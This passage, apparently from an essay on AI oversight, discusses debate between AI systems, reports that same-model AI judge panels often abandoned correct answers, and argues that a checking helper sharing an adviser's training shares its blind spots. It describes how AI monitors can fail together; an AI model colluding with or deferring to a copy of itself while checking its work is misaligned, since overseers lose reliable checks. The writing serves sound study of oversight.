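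Debate doesn't require an honest helper, only that the contest favour the truth. The evidence that it does is mixed. Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss cases after a debate. When all three judges on a panel were copies of one model, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models showed the reverse pattern, although with three judges the difference between the two kinds of panel could have been due to chance.

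Variety also matters for the regress. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, the same model wrote both the answers and the advice on how to check them. A helper that shares the adviser's training is likely to share some of its blind spots. If two debaters both lack information about a test, for example, neither will mention it. A person who can't judge either system's reasoning can at least ask whether the helper comes from a different developer, draws on different data or has a record of catching this adviser's mistakes. This is still indirect judgement, but the claim being judged is narrower and easier to test. A hospital can plant known errors in old recommendations and count how many the helper finds.
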